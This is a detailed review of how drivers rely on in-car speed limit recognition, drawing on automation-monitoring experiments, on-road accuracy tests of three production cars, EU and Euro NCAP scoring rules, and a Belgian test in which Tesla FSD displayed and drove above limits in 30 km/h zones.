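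The road itself is one remaining clue to the speed limit. Charlton reports that wide roads with painted medians and good visibility suggest a high limit to drivers, and that footpaths and nearby houses suggest a low one. When the clues conflict, the driver may start searching for a sign. But the clues mislead when an authority lowers the limit without rebuilding the road. Drivers may also not know what a clue means. Few of those interviewed at the four sites knew what the presence or absence of street lighting indicated about the limit.

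The speed of other traffic can be just as misleading a clue to the limit. When New Zealand cut the limit on a stretch of State Highway 5 from 100 to 80 km/h, Charlton found that the average northbound speed went from 90 to 92 km/h immediately afterwards. Seven weeks later, drivers were back at their old speeds or slightly above them. Many may have seen the new signs and disagreed with the lower limit, but a newcomer who had missed the sign and kept up with the traffic would have been about 10 km/h over the limit.

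Repeater signs are the most reliable remaining clue because they show the limit directly. In the Federal Highway Administration's road test, adding a second sign shortly after the first raised the chance that a driver looked at one or both from 25% to 43%. That is close to the 44% expected if each sign had an independent 25% chance of being looked at (1 − 0.75² = 44%). The motorway experiment suggests that repeating a sign does not raise the chance of noticing a change as predictably, because the same wrong expectation can persist through several signs.

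### Drivers as a benchmark and a backup

Drivers with sign recognition should be compared with real drivers who lack it, not with one who reads every sign. When asked, unaided drivers fail to give the correct limit roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time. This is similar to the error rate of the poorest car in the Thatcham Research test, although the two figures come from different roads and kinds of test. Suppose a car displays 100 wrong limits and its driver fails to notice 90 of the errors. Over-reliance cannot explain all 90, because a driver with no display would probably have missed 20 to 25 of the 100 signs anyway.

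When some signs are hidden from both the driver and the camera, the two miss the same sign more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose that, of 1,000 signs, the camera misses 100 and the driver misses 250. If their errors are independent, they both miss about 25 signs. Now suppose that 50 of the signs are behind hedges, where neither can read them. The camera then misses 50 of the other 950 and the driver misses 200, so if these errors are independent, both miss about 10 more (950 × 50/950 × 200/950). That makes about 60 signs that both miss, instead of 25, although the total each misses is unchanged.

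Hedges, low sun, dirt on the windscreen and a lorry in the next lane can block a driver's view of a sign as well as a camera's. In the Federal Highway Administration's road test, foliage hid one speed limit sign until drivers were close to it, and none of them looked at the sign. Clutter may also make signs harder for people to find. The road test showed no predictable effect of a sign's surroundings, but in separate tests with 13 people who were not driving, speed limit signs were about half as detectable against light or cluttered backgrounds as against dark, uncluttered ones.

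Poor sign placement affects drivers and cameras less equally. Borowsky, Shinar and colleagues, in *The relation between driving experience and recognition of road signs*, found that experienced drivers misidentified signs on the unexpected side of the road and did worse than new drivers. A camera has no habit of searching one side of the road, but it can still fail to read a sign that is turned away or far from the lane, because the sign appears too small or at too sharp an angle.

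The driver and the camera are less likely to make other errors together. A driver is unlikely to mistake the sticker on a bus for the road's speed limit, and a camera does not stop reading signs because it has passed them many times. The map, however, can share a driver's error. If a council lowered a limit last month, the map and a commuter's memory may both still have the old limit, and only the camera is likely to detect the new one.

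## Experiments on failures that the system does not announce

To measure how much more drivers miss when they rely on automation than when they drive unaided, researchers make the automation fail without warning at a chosen moment and record whether participants notice. The first experiments used simulated aircraft instruments, and later ones used simulated cars, nearly always cars that steer or brake for the driver. No known experiment has measured how many drivers notice a wrong speed limit displayed inside the car. The evidence on sign reading is therefore indirect, and it is strongest where the failure resembles a wrong number on a panel.

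### A computer that watched the gauges

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three cockpit tasks on one screen. They had to keep a target centred with a joystick and switch pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer monitored four gauges for them. Occasionally a gauge's pointer shifted away from the middle of its scale. If the computer detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four seconds. If the computer missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press a key. If the person missed it too, the fault disappeared after ten seconds.

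This setup is quite similar to a speed limit display. The green light indicated that all was well when it wasn't, and people who missed a fault got no sign that they had missed it.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group, the computer caught the same number in every block, 14 for half of these people and 9 for the rest. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and 9. The two groups had spotted faults about equally well when they watched the gauges without the computer. From the second block onwards, the people with changing reliability caught significantly more of the computer's misses, and after the fourth block they caught over 80%. The people with constant reliability stayed at a low level. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that constant reliability led to substantially worse detection after about 20 minutes, but that people detected failures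 very efficiently under both conditions when watching the gauges was their only task.

In the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults per block did not watch it significantly better than people whose computer missed two, even though they had many more chances to discover how poor it was. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the result casts doubt on the hope that drivers will automatically watch a bad sign reader more closely than a good one. The better computer missed one fault in eight, a rate similar to that of the best car in the Thatcham Research test.

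For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the computer off without telling anyone. The people who had worked with a computer of constant reliability improved, but they never caught up with the others. A driver who has stopped checking signs might be similarly slow to start again after entering a country whose signs the car reads badly.

It is less clear which of the two groups a driver resembles. If a car reads nearly every motorway sign but misses many at roadworks, its changing reliability should keep the driver alert, but only if the driver notices some of the errors. The pointers stayed out of place for up to ten seconds on a screen that participants were already looking at. A driver has less time to look at a sign, and could believe the car's reliability is steady when it varies widely.

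The researchers had also told both groups to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. That could explain why people neglected the gauges, but not why one group neglected them more.

In another experiment in the same report, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and occasionally performed it slightly badly. When the researchers later asked what people had noticed, people reported 50% of the slips in tracking, 40% in watching the gauges and 25% in managing the fuel. These figures are rough because only six people supervised each task and the results depend partly on memory. The experiment is still relevant to sign recognition because the slips required no response, and a wrong speed limit often seems to require none either.

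People can miss brief, subtle hazards even when watching for them is their only job. Sixty licensed drivers took a 40-minute simulated drive through fog in a partially automated car. Vehicles appeared at junctions for about a third of a second each, and the drivers had to spot the dangerous ones, which stuck out 38 cm into their lane. They detected fewer of these after the first ten minutes, and fewer when vehicles appeared every two seconds instead of every four. The effect of the faster pace counts against the idea that monitoring fails because drivers have too little to do. False alarms also became less frequent, so part of the decline over time may have been a growing reluctance to press the button. A speed limit sign stays in view longer than these vehicles did but not as long as the misplaced pointers, so neither result establishes how well an undistracted driver would do.

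### Failures the driver can see or feel

When a car starts to leave its lane, attentive drivers nearly always notice. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, tested 30 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks.) The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. Each person completed two drives, and six times in each drive the automation switched off without warning and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees. In both drives, people read out words from roadside message signs, and in one they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

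The drivers caught all 360 failures, taking about 1.5 seconds on average without the arrows and 2.2 seconds with them. The car strayed into the next lane 50 times, 35 of them in the drive with the arrows.

The written instructions had told the drivers that the automation would fail without warning. The drivers soon got used to the failures, and their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds at the first to 1.6 seconds at the third. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can respond when they expect a failure.

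Drivers also took over faster when the cue was stronger. On a bend, where the car soon pointed visibly in the wrong direction, they took over after 1.5 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds on a straight road.

Eye tracking suggests how the drivers confirmed that something was wrong. In the drive without the arrows, 19% of their fixations were on the area of the instrument panel and steering wheel before a failure, and 33% in the two seconds after it. A small movement of the car probably prompted many of them to look down at the panel, which correctly showed that the automation was off. When a system misses a speed limit sign, the car makes no such movement and the panel doesn't show that anything is wrong.

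*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of a weaker cue more precisely. Twenty people, most of them with driving licences, supervised a simulated car on bends at about 18 mph. In each 15-second trial the car began to drift off its line. The fastest drift would have taken it off the road in just over two seconds, and the slowest in nearly 20. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

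Let F be the number of seconds in which the car would leave the road if nobody acted. When the average driver took over, the time remaining was about

0.33 + 0.36F,

so the driver's reaction time was

F − (0.33 + 0.36F) = 0.64F − 0.33.

Drivers react after about 0.95 seconds when F is 2 seconds, leaving 1.05 seconds to spare, and after about 4.8 seconds when F is 8 seconds, leaving 3.2 seconds. They took much longer to react to gentle failures but still had more time left. In about one trial in seven, the driver had not taken over by the end, usually because the drift was so slow.

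Braking shows the same pattern. Mole and colleagues report that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers reacted later when adaptive cruise control failed silently than when they were driving manually, and later still when the failure was less critical. Both groups favour the explanation that drivers accumulate evidence of an error, such as the growing image of the car ahead, until they have enough to act on. Under automation, the evidence may build up more slowly, or drivers may disregard the part they expect the car to handle.

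A wrong speed limit has no F, and the error does not grow as the car drives on, so the formula can't predict when a driver would notice it. If the explanation is right, some drivers would never gather enough evidence to notice.

Mole and colleagues also attributed about 61% of the variability in their predictions to the same driver responding sooner on some trials than on others, and about 35% to differences between drivers. This fits the weak evidence for complacency as a personality trait, and it means that a driver who usually catches failures promptly will sometimes be slow.

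### A red light in plain view

Drivers did much worse when the car seemed to be behaving normally. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, de Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) had 24 people, mostly students at the University of Southampton, drive through a simulated town four times with different amounts of automation. In two of the four sessions, the automation handled both speed and steering at junctions. It normally slowed the car almost to a stop at a red light, but at two junctions in each of these sessions it slowed the car to 11 km/h and then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the light. It did not alert the driver, and the car rolled through the light unless the driver intervened.

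In the session where the automation worked only around junctions, eight drivers ran one of the two red lights and two ran both, so 12 of 48 encounters with a red light (25%) ended in a driver running it. In the session with automation throughout, eight drivers ran a red light. When the same people drove manually, each met nine lights that turned red as they approached, and four drivers ran at least one. If each of those four ran only one, that is 4 of 216 encounters, or about 2%.

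The drivers weren't generally inattentive. Once in each session a pedestrian or a Dalmatian walked into the road, and there was only one collision, while the driver was in full manual control. In a second experiment, 27 other people had to brake when a red "stop" image appeared on the screen. They took about a second or less on average, whatever the level of automation. They also had to brake when the car in front stopped suddenly, and five drivers hit it, all of them using adaptive cruise control.

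The failure at the red light resembles a missed speed limit sign more closely than any other failure in the driving experiments. The driver could see the signal, the automation didn't act on it, and the car's behaviour until then looked right. The drivers probably took the slowing as evidence that the car had dealt with the light, much as a driver may take a number on the panel as evidence that the camera has read the latest sign. However, a red light should be easier to notice than a sign because it stays in view all the way to the junction. The engine note also changed when the automation switched off, which drivers could easily overlook, but a missed sign provides no such cue.

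These drivers had to intervene about once every three minutes and knew that the automation might fail. People do worse when a failure surprises them. De Winter and colleagues cite an experiment in which the automation failed just before a curve while people were busy with a task on an in-car display, and all of them veered off the road. De Winter and colleagues also compare their own drivers' one-second response to the stop image with the 3.5 seconds that Young and Stanton measured after an unexpected automation failure.

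Silent failures are even harder to catch when the driver is looking away. In *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness*, Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues (2023) had people deal with email on a phone while supervising a partially automated car in a high-fidelity simulator. The automation then failed silently as the car approached a hazard. The three drivers who took longest to look up could not regain control before they hit it. A driver who looks up late can still see a hazard in the lane, but may already have passed a speed limit sign.

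### What a missed obstacle does to trust

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, tested recognition errors directly, though with obstacles instead of signs. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 rode in a simulated self-driving car that was supposed to detect obstacles ahead and issue a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. Each 18-minute drive had 15 events, and the car got 93%, 80% or 60% of them right, making one, three or six errors. In some drives the errors were misses, where the car gave no warning of a real obstacle, and in others they were false alarms on a clear road. After every event, people rated their trust in the car from 0 to 100.

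At the two lower levels of reliability, people trusted the car less when it missed obstacles than when it gave false alarms. Their trust rose a little after correct warnings but never recovered to the level of trust people had in the most reliable car.

After the car missed an obstacle, drivers were about 0.41 seconds slower to take control at the next event, so lower trust did not lead to better supervision. After a false alarm they were 0.14 seconds faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Liu associate misses with a higher mental load and poorer readiness to take control, and drivers may also have hesitated before believing the next warning.

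Overall, takeovers were 0.65 seconds slower after misses than after correct warnings. The gap was largest with the most reliable system, reaching 1.57 seconds (6.09 against 4.52) when the car was 93% reliable and people were also searching for a letter on a tablet. This is what one would expect if people stop watching a system that is nearly always right.

The effect on trust probably does not carry over to speed limits. An obstacle in the lane makes the car's mistake obvious, and the researchers asked for a rating right afterwards, but a driver may never notice that the camera missed a sign. On the road, false alarms may well damage trust in sign reading more than misses do, the opposite of the result with obstacles.

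### When only the display is wrong

*Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which the information in the car failed while the driving carried on faultlessly, as happens when sign recognition gives a wrong speed limit. The study recruited 38 people for a simulator in Coventry. The simulated car could steer, keep its speed and overtake by itself on a motorway, and people did a word search on paper while it drove. They could take control whenever they liked, but the car never prompted them to.

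In one drive, the car overtook another vehicle without its turn signals coming on. Neither the touchscreen nor the instrument panel showed the signals, and there was no warning of the fault. In another drive, a ransom demand for £200 in Bitcoin, which included the participant's name, appeared on the touchscreen during the manoeuvre. In a third drive, nothing went wrong.

| | No fault | Silent fault | Ransom message |
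|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took control | 0 | 6 of 32 | 9 of 33 |
| Drivers who went back to the word search | – | 32 | 24 |

(The software lost some of the driving data, so the totals differ.)

After the silent fault, 26 of 32 drivers (81%) left the car in control, but this doesn't show that they missed the fault. They may have noticed it and decided that it didn't matter, since 24 of 33 drivers also left the car in control after the ransom message, which they can hardly have overlooked. The difference between six takeovers after the silent fault and nine after the ransom message was not statistically significant. The word search is more informative, because significantly more people returned to it after the silent fault. Payre and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust, and it at least shows that the silent fault disturbed people less.

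The people who kept the automation on after the silent fault had reported higher trust than those who took control. This fits the theory that trusting people intervene less, but it doesn't show that trust kept them from noticing the fault.

A wrong speed limit also differs from a missing turn signal because it puts a plausible number where the right one should be, rather than leaving something out. The car was SAE Level 3, which doesn't require constant supervision, and the researchers gave people a task that kept their eyes off the road. Someone driving at a displayed limit has to look at the road anyway, so they have a better chance of seeing the sign that contradicts the panel.

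In another simulator experiment, *Driving Behaviour and Usability*, Payre and Diels showed 20 drivers the correct variable limits from motorway gantries on a phone fixed to the centre console. Each limit appeared when the car was 250 or 500 metres from the gantry. The drivers complied with the limits on the phone. If people adjust their speed to a correct number in the car, they would probably adjust it to a wrong one too, at least until they read the gantry. Nobody seems to have tested whether they would read it, or which number they would then believe. The motorway experiment by Harms and Brookhuis gives some reason for doubt, since more than half of the drivers missed a change from 80 to 100, and a panel that still displayed 80 would have confirmed what they expected.

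Two online surveys tested whether people know when sign-reading software is likely to fail. In *Drivers' Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues showed students an ordinary stop sign and one with a coloured pattern designed to fool image classifiers. The students expected the software to find the altered sign harder, but still overestimated how well it would read it. In *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues surveyed 230 people about 11 types of sign, including speed limits, that had been altered to fool the software. Some of the alterations were almost invisible. People rated the software as less capable than themselves, but again overestimated how well it would read the altered signs.

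A driver with this belief who saw a readable sign would assume that the car had read it too, and would have no reason to check the panel. But the surveys measured the opinions of people who were not driving. The researchers also did not test the pictures on a production car. They assumed from earlier research on such attacks that the software would fail, and they asked about "current AI technology" without naming a system, so someone who expected a newer system to read the signs correctly was not necessarily wrong. Deliberately altered signs are also a poor guide to everyday errors such as the one with the bus sticker in Prague.

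### From the simulator to the road

Nearly all of these experiments packed failures closely together and told people, more or less plainly, to expect them.

| Experiment | Failures | Equivalent per hour | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 2 or 7 in 10 minutes | 12 or 42 | The automation was not completely reliable |
| de Winter and colleagues, red lights | 2 in about 12 minutes | 10 | It might fail at any time |
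| Louw and colleagues | 6 in about 12 minutes | 30 | It would fail without warning |
| Mole and colleagues | 1 in 15 seconds | 240 | They had to keep the car on the road |
| Chen and Liu | 1, 3 or 6 in 18 minutes | 3, 10 or 20 | They had practised with the types of error |
| Payre and colleagues, silent fault | 1 in 12 minutes | 5 | They were responsible if the system failed |

Such frequent failures are very unrealistic for steering, because a production car that lost its lane ten times an hour would be unsaleable, but they are less so for sign reading. If a driver passes 20 changes of limit in an hour, the error rates from the Thatcham Research test, between one in ten and one in four, would mean two to five wrong limits. Failures were about as frequent with Chen and Liu's most reliable car and in Payre and colleagues' silent drive. Frequent failures may therefore distort the results less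 for sign reading than for the functions that researchers tested.

Forewarning remains a problem because participants who expect a failure may respond faster than other drivers. Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers take about one second longer to respond to their first takeover request than to later ones. They calculated that, with the same delay, more than 75% of silent failures in which a car goes straight on at a typical bend would end with the car out of its lane. They regard their original predictions, in which cars left the road in about 1% of failures and more often in critical ones, as a best case.

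The absence of danger could also have the opposite effect, since a real threat may make drivers more alert than a simulated one, as Louw and colleagues point out. Even a real threat isn't always enough to prevent a crash. In an experiment they cite with real cars on a test track, over a quarter of the drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag although they were looking at it and had received detailed instructions about the system's limits. Someone in a simulator risks neither a fine nor hitting a pedestrian, so they have little reason to care whether the limit is 30 or 50. An experiment with wrong limits could therefore make drivers look more careless than they are.

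Simulators also reproduce the feel of driving imperfectly. Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move and had no engine sound, which may have delayed some responses. In de Winter and colleagues' experiments, the lane position of people driving manually had a standard deviation of 0.23 to 0.27 metres, compared with 0.15 to 0.20 metres on real roads. This matters less for sign reading, because drivers usually can't feel that the system has misread a speed limit.

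The short sessions are a more serious limitation. De Winter and colleagues' participants drove for a total of 25 to 50 minutes, and many were students with little driving experience. Parasuraman and colleagues found that monitoring deteriorated within about 20 minutes, so a short session can reveal the effect, but not whether drivers who use traffic sign recognition for a year keep getting worse or learn where it fails.

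Limit-linked cruise control comes closest to the steering and braking experiments, because the driver can feel some of its errors. Drivers in Louw and colleagues' experiment reacted to a very small movement within a couple of seconds. But speeding up, unlike drifting out of the lane, may be a correct response to a higher limit, so the driver has to know what limit the last sign showed to tell whether the car has made an error.

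## Tests of production cars on roads and tracks

The more often a car's display is wrong, the more drivers risk by not reading the signs themselves. Recent tests of cars on sale found that error rates differ widely between models, and even for a single car the rate depends heavily on what the testers count.

### Three cars on British roads

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, published its results in June 2026. Its testers spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 on many kinds of road, covering a little over 4,500 miles, according to Auto Express. They scored each car in two ways. Distance-based accuracy is the share of the distance driven with the correct limit displayed. Event-based accuracy is the share of scored events, here changes of limit, that the car handles correctly and in time.

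| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy | Changes of limit it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | About 1 in 4 |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | About 1 in 6 |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% | About 1 in 10 |

The testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*. A car that took three seconds to show the correct limit presumably still lost the mark, so some of these errors may have been correct but late readings.

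The differences between the cars are probably real. If each car covered about 1,500 miles and the speed limit changed every three miles, each car passed about 500 changes, and chance would shift its event-based score by no more than about four percentage points either way. But Thatcham Research estimates that the three systems represent only 10% of those in new cars, so the results are a poor guide to the other 90%.

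The BMW made the fewest errors, but Yousif Al-Ani, who leads this work at Thatcham Research, told Auto Express that its wrong readings were much further out than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. In a 30 mph zone, a display of 70 is more dangerous than one of 40 if the driver or the cruise control follows it, but it is also easier to recognise as wrong.

All three cars sometimes displayed limits that do not exist in British law, namely 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani proposes having manufacturers filter out such readings. A filter would help most in cars with cruise control linked to the speed limit, which may brake or accelerate sharply in response to them. For a driver who only looks at the display, it would improve accuracy but leave the errors that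 are harder to notice, such as a plausible 40 in place of 30.

A car with both a camera and a map can still perform poorly. The MG ZS came last, although Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, notes that its hybrid version combines the two. The Tesla had trouble with LED signs and in the countryside, where its map was weaker.

The press coverage of the test does not separate displayed limits that were too high, which let a driver speed without a warning, from those that were too low. If half of the BMW's errors were too high, its driver would encounter such an error about once every 20 changes of limit. Thatcham Research mainly worries that errors will make drivers lose confidence in the system and switch it off, but silent errors would not have that effect.

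### What a car has to pass

The MG got one in four speed limit changes wrong but still scored above the EU's minimum for approval. The European Commission requires two kinds of test. In the first, a testing laboratory chooses at least three signs that show a number and at least three that do not, including electronic signs. The numbered signs must be missing from the car's map so that the car cannot look them up. The car must respond correctly to every sign within two seconds of passing it.

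The second test is a long drive on public roads, which the laboratory scores by distance:

TP_D = (d_correct / d_total) × 100%.

Here d_total is the distance over which a sign or a national rule set the limit, and d_correct is the part of that distance where the car had the correct limit. TP_D stands for "true positive distance". A car needs a TP_D of at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each of three types of road.

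The manufacturer agrees the route for the road drive with the laboratory and the approval authority, though they must not choose a route so extreme that it decides the result. The laboratory may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the drive. Where a limit depends on rain or the time of day, the car passes that stretch if it shows the limit for the most common condition. The two-second rule does not apply on the road drive, where the car only has to adopt the new limit within a "reasonable distance" of the point where it begins.

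Approval also requires the manufacturer to keep the system this reliable for at least 14 years after building the car, although it must supply free map updates for only seven.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but they influence buyers. Until 2025, its testers checked speed limit displays on a route of only 100 km, according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*. Under that test, they rated speed assistance as "adequate" in both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series, which includes the i5, according to Autocar. The best and the worst of Thatcham Research's three cars therefore received the same rating. Since 2026, testers have driven each model more than 2,000 km, using onboard laser ranging, radar and cameras to establish the true limit.

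Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) scores the new drive with two formulas:

KPI_Distance = D_correct / D_total

KPI_Event = E_correct / E_total.

D is distance and E is the number of events. An event occurs when either the true limit or the displayed limit changes. If a car in a 50 zone displays 100 after reading a sticker on a bus, then corrects itself after 200 metres, its distance score hardly changes, but the error adds an event that the car gets wrong. The car can also earn credit for ignoring a sign that applies only in snow or only to other types of vehicle.

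| | EU approval drive | Euro NCAP drive from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 400 km, or over 300 km if the score has settled | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries |
| Choice of route | Laboratory, authority and manufacturer | Euro NCAP |
| Types of road | At least 25% each of urban roads, non-urban roads, and motorways or dual carriageways | 5–10% urban, 20–30% interurban, at least 60% highway |
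| Darkness | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Score | Distance | Distance and events |
| Timing of a change | "Reasonable distance" before or after | Two seconds before or after |
| Pass mark | 90% overall and 80% on each type of road | Above 80% for distance; for events, 80% or possibly 70% |
| Result of failing | No approval | Loss of up to four points |

Euro NCAP (2024) set the pass mark for events at more than 80%, but the July 2026 version of the protocol gives it as "> 80 -10%", which may mean that 70% is enough. On Thatcham Research's figures, the BMW and the Tesla would pass either way, while the MG, at 74.3%, would pass only at the lower mark. The comparison is rough because Thatcham Research scored only changes in the true limit. Al-Ani thinks the minimum should be 90%, which only the BMW reached.

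A manufacturer can also raise its event score by leaving out a type of limit that the car reads badly, because the event formula covers only the types that the manufacturer claims the car can handle. The distance formula covers every type. Leaving out a type might also lose the car points elsewhere in the assessment.

Euro NCAP awards only four of its 20 speed assistance points for accuracy, two for each formula. Cruise control linked to the speed limit is worth up to eight, and Euro NCAP does not appear to make those points depend on accuracy. To earn them, the car must adopt a new limit, or offer it to the driver, within five seconds of a change. A manufacturer could therefore gain more points by linking the cruise control to the displayed limit than by making that display accurate.

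### How 91% and 75% can describe the same drive

Consider a drive of 100 km with 20 changes of limit. The car gets five changes wrong, and each time it shows the wrong limit for 1.74 km before correcting itself. It is wrong for

5 × 1.74 = 8.7 km,

so its distance-based accuracy is 91.3%. It handled 15 of the 20 changes correctly, so its event-based accuracy is 75%. These are almost exactly the MG's two scores.

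The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how long each car's errors lasted. Let s be the average distance between changes of limit and w the average distance over which a wrong limit stays on the display. If every error begins at a change of limit, then

1 − distance-based accuracy = (1 − event-based accuracy) × w/s.

The ratio w/s is about 0.34 for the MG (0.087/0.257), 0.17 for the BMW and 0.12 for the Tesla. A wrong limit in the MG therefore lasted, on average, for about a third of the typical distance between changes, compared with about a sixth or less in the other two cars.

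If a wrong limit always stayed until the next change, and errors were equally likely on long and short stretches, w would equal s. All three cars did much better than that. They may have corrected the limit at a repeater sign or from the map, or many of their errors may have been late readings. The errors may also have clustered on short stretches, such as villages and roadworks, which would be less reassuring.

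Distance-based accuracy gives little weight to short stretches, even where a low limit protects pedestrians. For example, an EU approval drive of 400 km might include 100 km of urban roads with 40 zones, each 400 metres long, where the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h. A car that missed every zone but made no other error would show the wrong limit for 16 km. It would score 96% overall and 84% on urban roads, and pass. If these were the only limit changes on the route, its event-based score would be 50%, because it would be wrong at the start of every zone and right again at the end.

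Euro NCAP's distance formula penalises errors in towns even less. Urban roads make up at most a tenth of the route, so a car that was wrong on every urban kilometre could still score 90%. Its event score would probably be lower, which is a good reason to use both scores.

Event-based accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it counts a display that changes three seconds late and a display that is wrong for 20 km as one error each. Neither measure distinguishes a displayed limit that is 10 km/h too high from one that is 60 km/h too high, or from one that is too low.

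The event-based error rate is the relevant one for a driver deciding whether to compare a sign with the panel, because each change of limit is a separate occasion to check. In the earlier example with invented figures, checking was worthwhile if the chance of a wrong limit was above 2%. The BMW's distance-based error rate of 1.6% would suggest that its driver need not check, but its event-based rate of 9.7% means that the driver should check every time. A manufacturer that advertised 98% accuracy would be correct but could lead drivers to check too little.

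### A limit of 50 in a 30 zone

A car can do reasonably well on average and still be wrong nearly every time in one kind of place. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD). FSD is a partial automation system that also changes lanes and handles junctions.

A test of Tesla's self-driving mode (FSD) in Brussels ran from the evening of 20 July to the morning of 22 July, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*. Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* ("Summer test of FSD in Belgium showed problems with keeping to the speed limit") describes the method. The testers drove one new Model 3 for about 400 km in dry weather. They made 59 passes over 29 stretches of road in the Brussels region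 with a limit of 30 km/h, and scored the results by stretch, not by pass. They set the permitted offset above the limit to zero and switched off a function called Contextual Max Speed, so they had not set the car to exceed the limit it recognised.

The car went faster than 30 km/h on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Its highest speeds on each of those stretches averaged 44 km/h, according to Auto.cz, though news reports gave this figure as its average speed. According to World Health Organization figures cited in Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

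Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that in many cases the car read the sign correctly and showed the 30 limit on its screen. A few seconds later, although the car had passed no new sign, the displayed limit changed to 50 and the car chose its speed to match. The displayed limit was wrong on about 90% of the stretches, but the car exceeded 30 on only 55%. On at least a third of the stretches, therefore, the display must have been wrong while the car stayed within the true limit. A driver on those stretches could not have felt that anything was wrong.

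The error therefore seems to have come mainly from the software step that decides which limit applies, not from the camera. The test could not show whether an outdated map or some other rule overrode the sign. The signs were not hard to read, since the ordinary sign recognition in a Citroën C3 read every one correctly on the same stretches and always displayed 30.

The Tesla also did poorly in other places with low limits. In residential zones with a limit of 20 km/h, it drove too fast at five of the 12 places tested, and at two-thirds of them it displayed a higher limit, usually 30 or 50. On six cycle streets, where the limit is 30 and cars may not overtake cyclists, it never displayed the correct limit. It tried several times to overtake cyclists, and the driver had to stop some of the attempts. Johanna.be also found that the car was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists and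 often gave way to them.

The test covered one car, one software version and 29 stretches that the testers had picked because they had a low limit, so it can't show how often FSD is wrong on all roads. Even if the stretches were a random sample of Brussels' 30 zones, the true share on which this car would speed could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. The result does show how misleading an average can be. In Thatcham Research's test, another Tesla model was right at 82.6% of changes in Britain, and a driver who expected similar accuracy in Brussels' 30 zones would have been badly wrong.

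Johanna.be did not test whether ordinary drivers would have noticed the error. The screen briefly showed the 30 before the 50, which gave the supervising driver one cue that a missed sign does not provide. But anyone who looked down a few seconds later saw only the 50, and a car driving at 44 would have seemed to confirm it.

FSD has had trouble with low limits elsewhere too. A University of Queensland team (2026) used it for 100 days in Australia and had to intervene more than 90% of the time at limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those near schools. Once, FSD obeyed a school limit in the evening, long after the limit had ended for the day.

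### How the authorities and Tesla responded

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries accepted its decision. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that included more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Johanna.be sent its report to RDW and to the Flemish transport ministry on 7 September and asked both to reconsider.

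According to *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, RDW promised to consider the report as part of its monitoring but said any conclusion would need a thorough evaluation of all relevant information. Xavier Lesenne, the ministry's spokesperson, described FSD as a learning system that adapts over time, and said the driver "remains 100% responsible" and must be ready to intervene. Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

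Lesenne's answer is legally correct, but it depends on drivers catching an error that the display does not indicate. If the panel shows 50 in a 30 zone, the driver must have seen the sign, remember it and trust it over the car to notice the mistake.

In early September, Tesla released data from more than 100 million km of driving in five European countries, according to Auto.cz. Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 4.1 times fewer collisions than Teslas driven manually, and that FSD matches its speed to the surrounding traffic. These data cover far more driving than Johanna.be's 400 km. However, FSD could make frequent errors in 30 km/h zones and still have a low overall collision rate, because those zones make up a small part of all driving.

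In *Article 39*, an undated set of studies in support of EU approval, Tesla asked for permission to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to keep up with other traffic. To support the request, it examined 708 randomly chosen moments in Europe when the car was above the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was at or below the median speed of surrounding vehicles, and in 99.9% it was no faster than the fastest of them.

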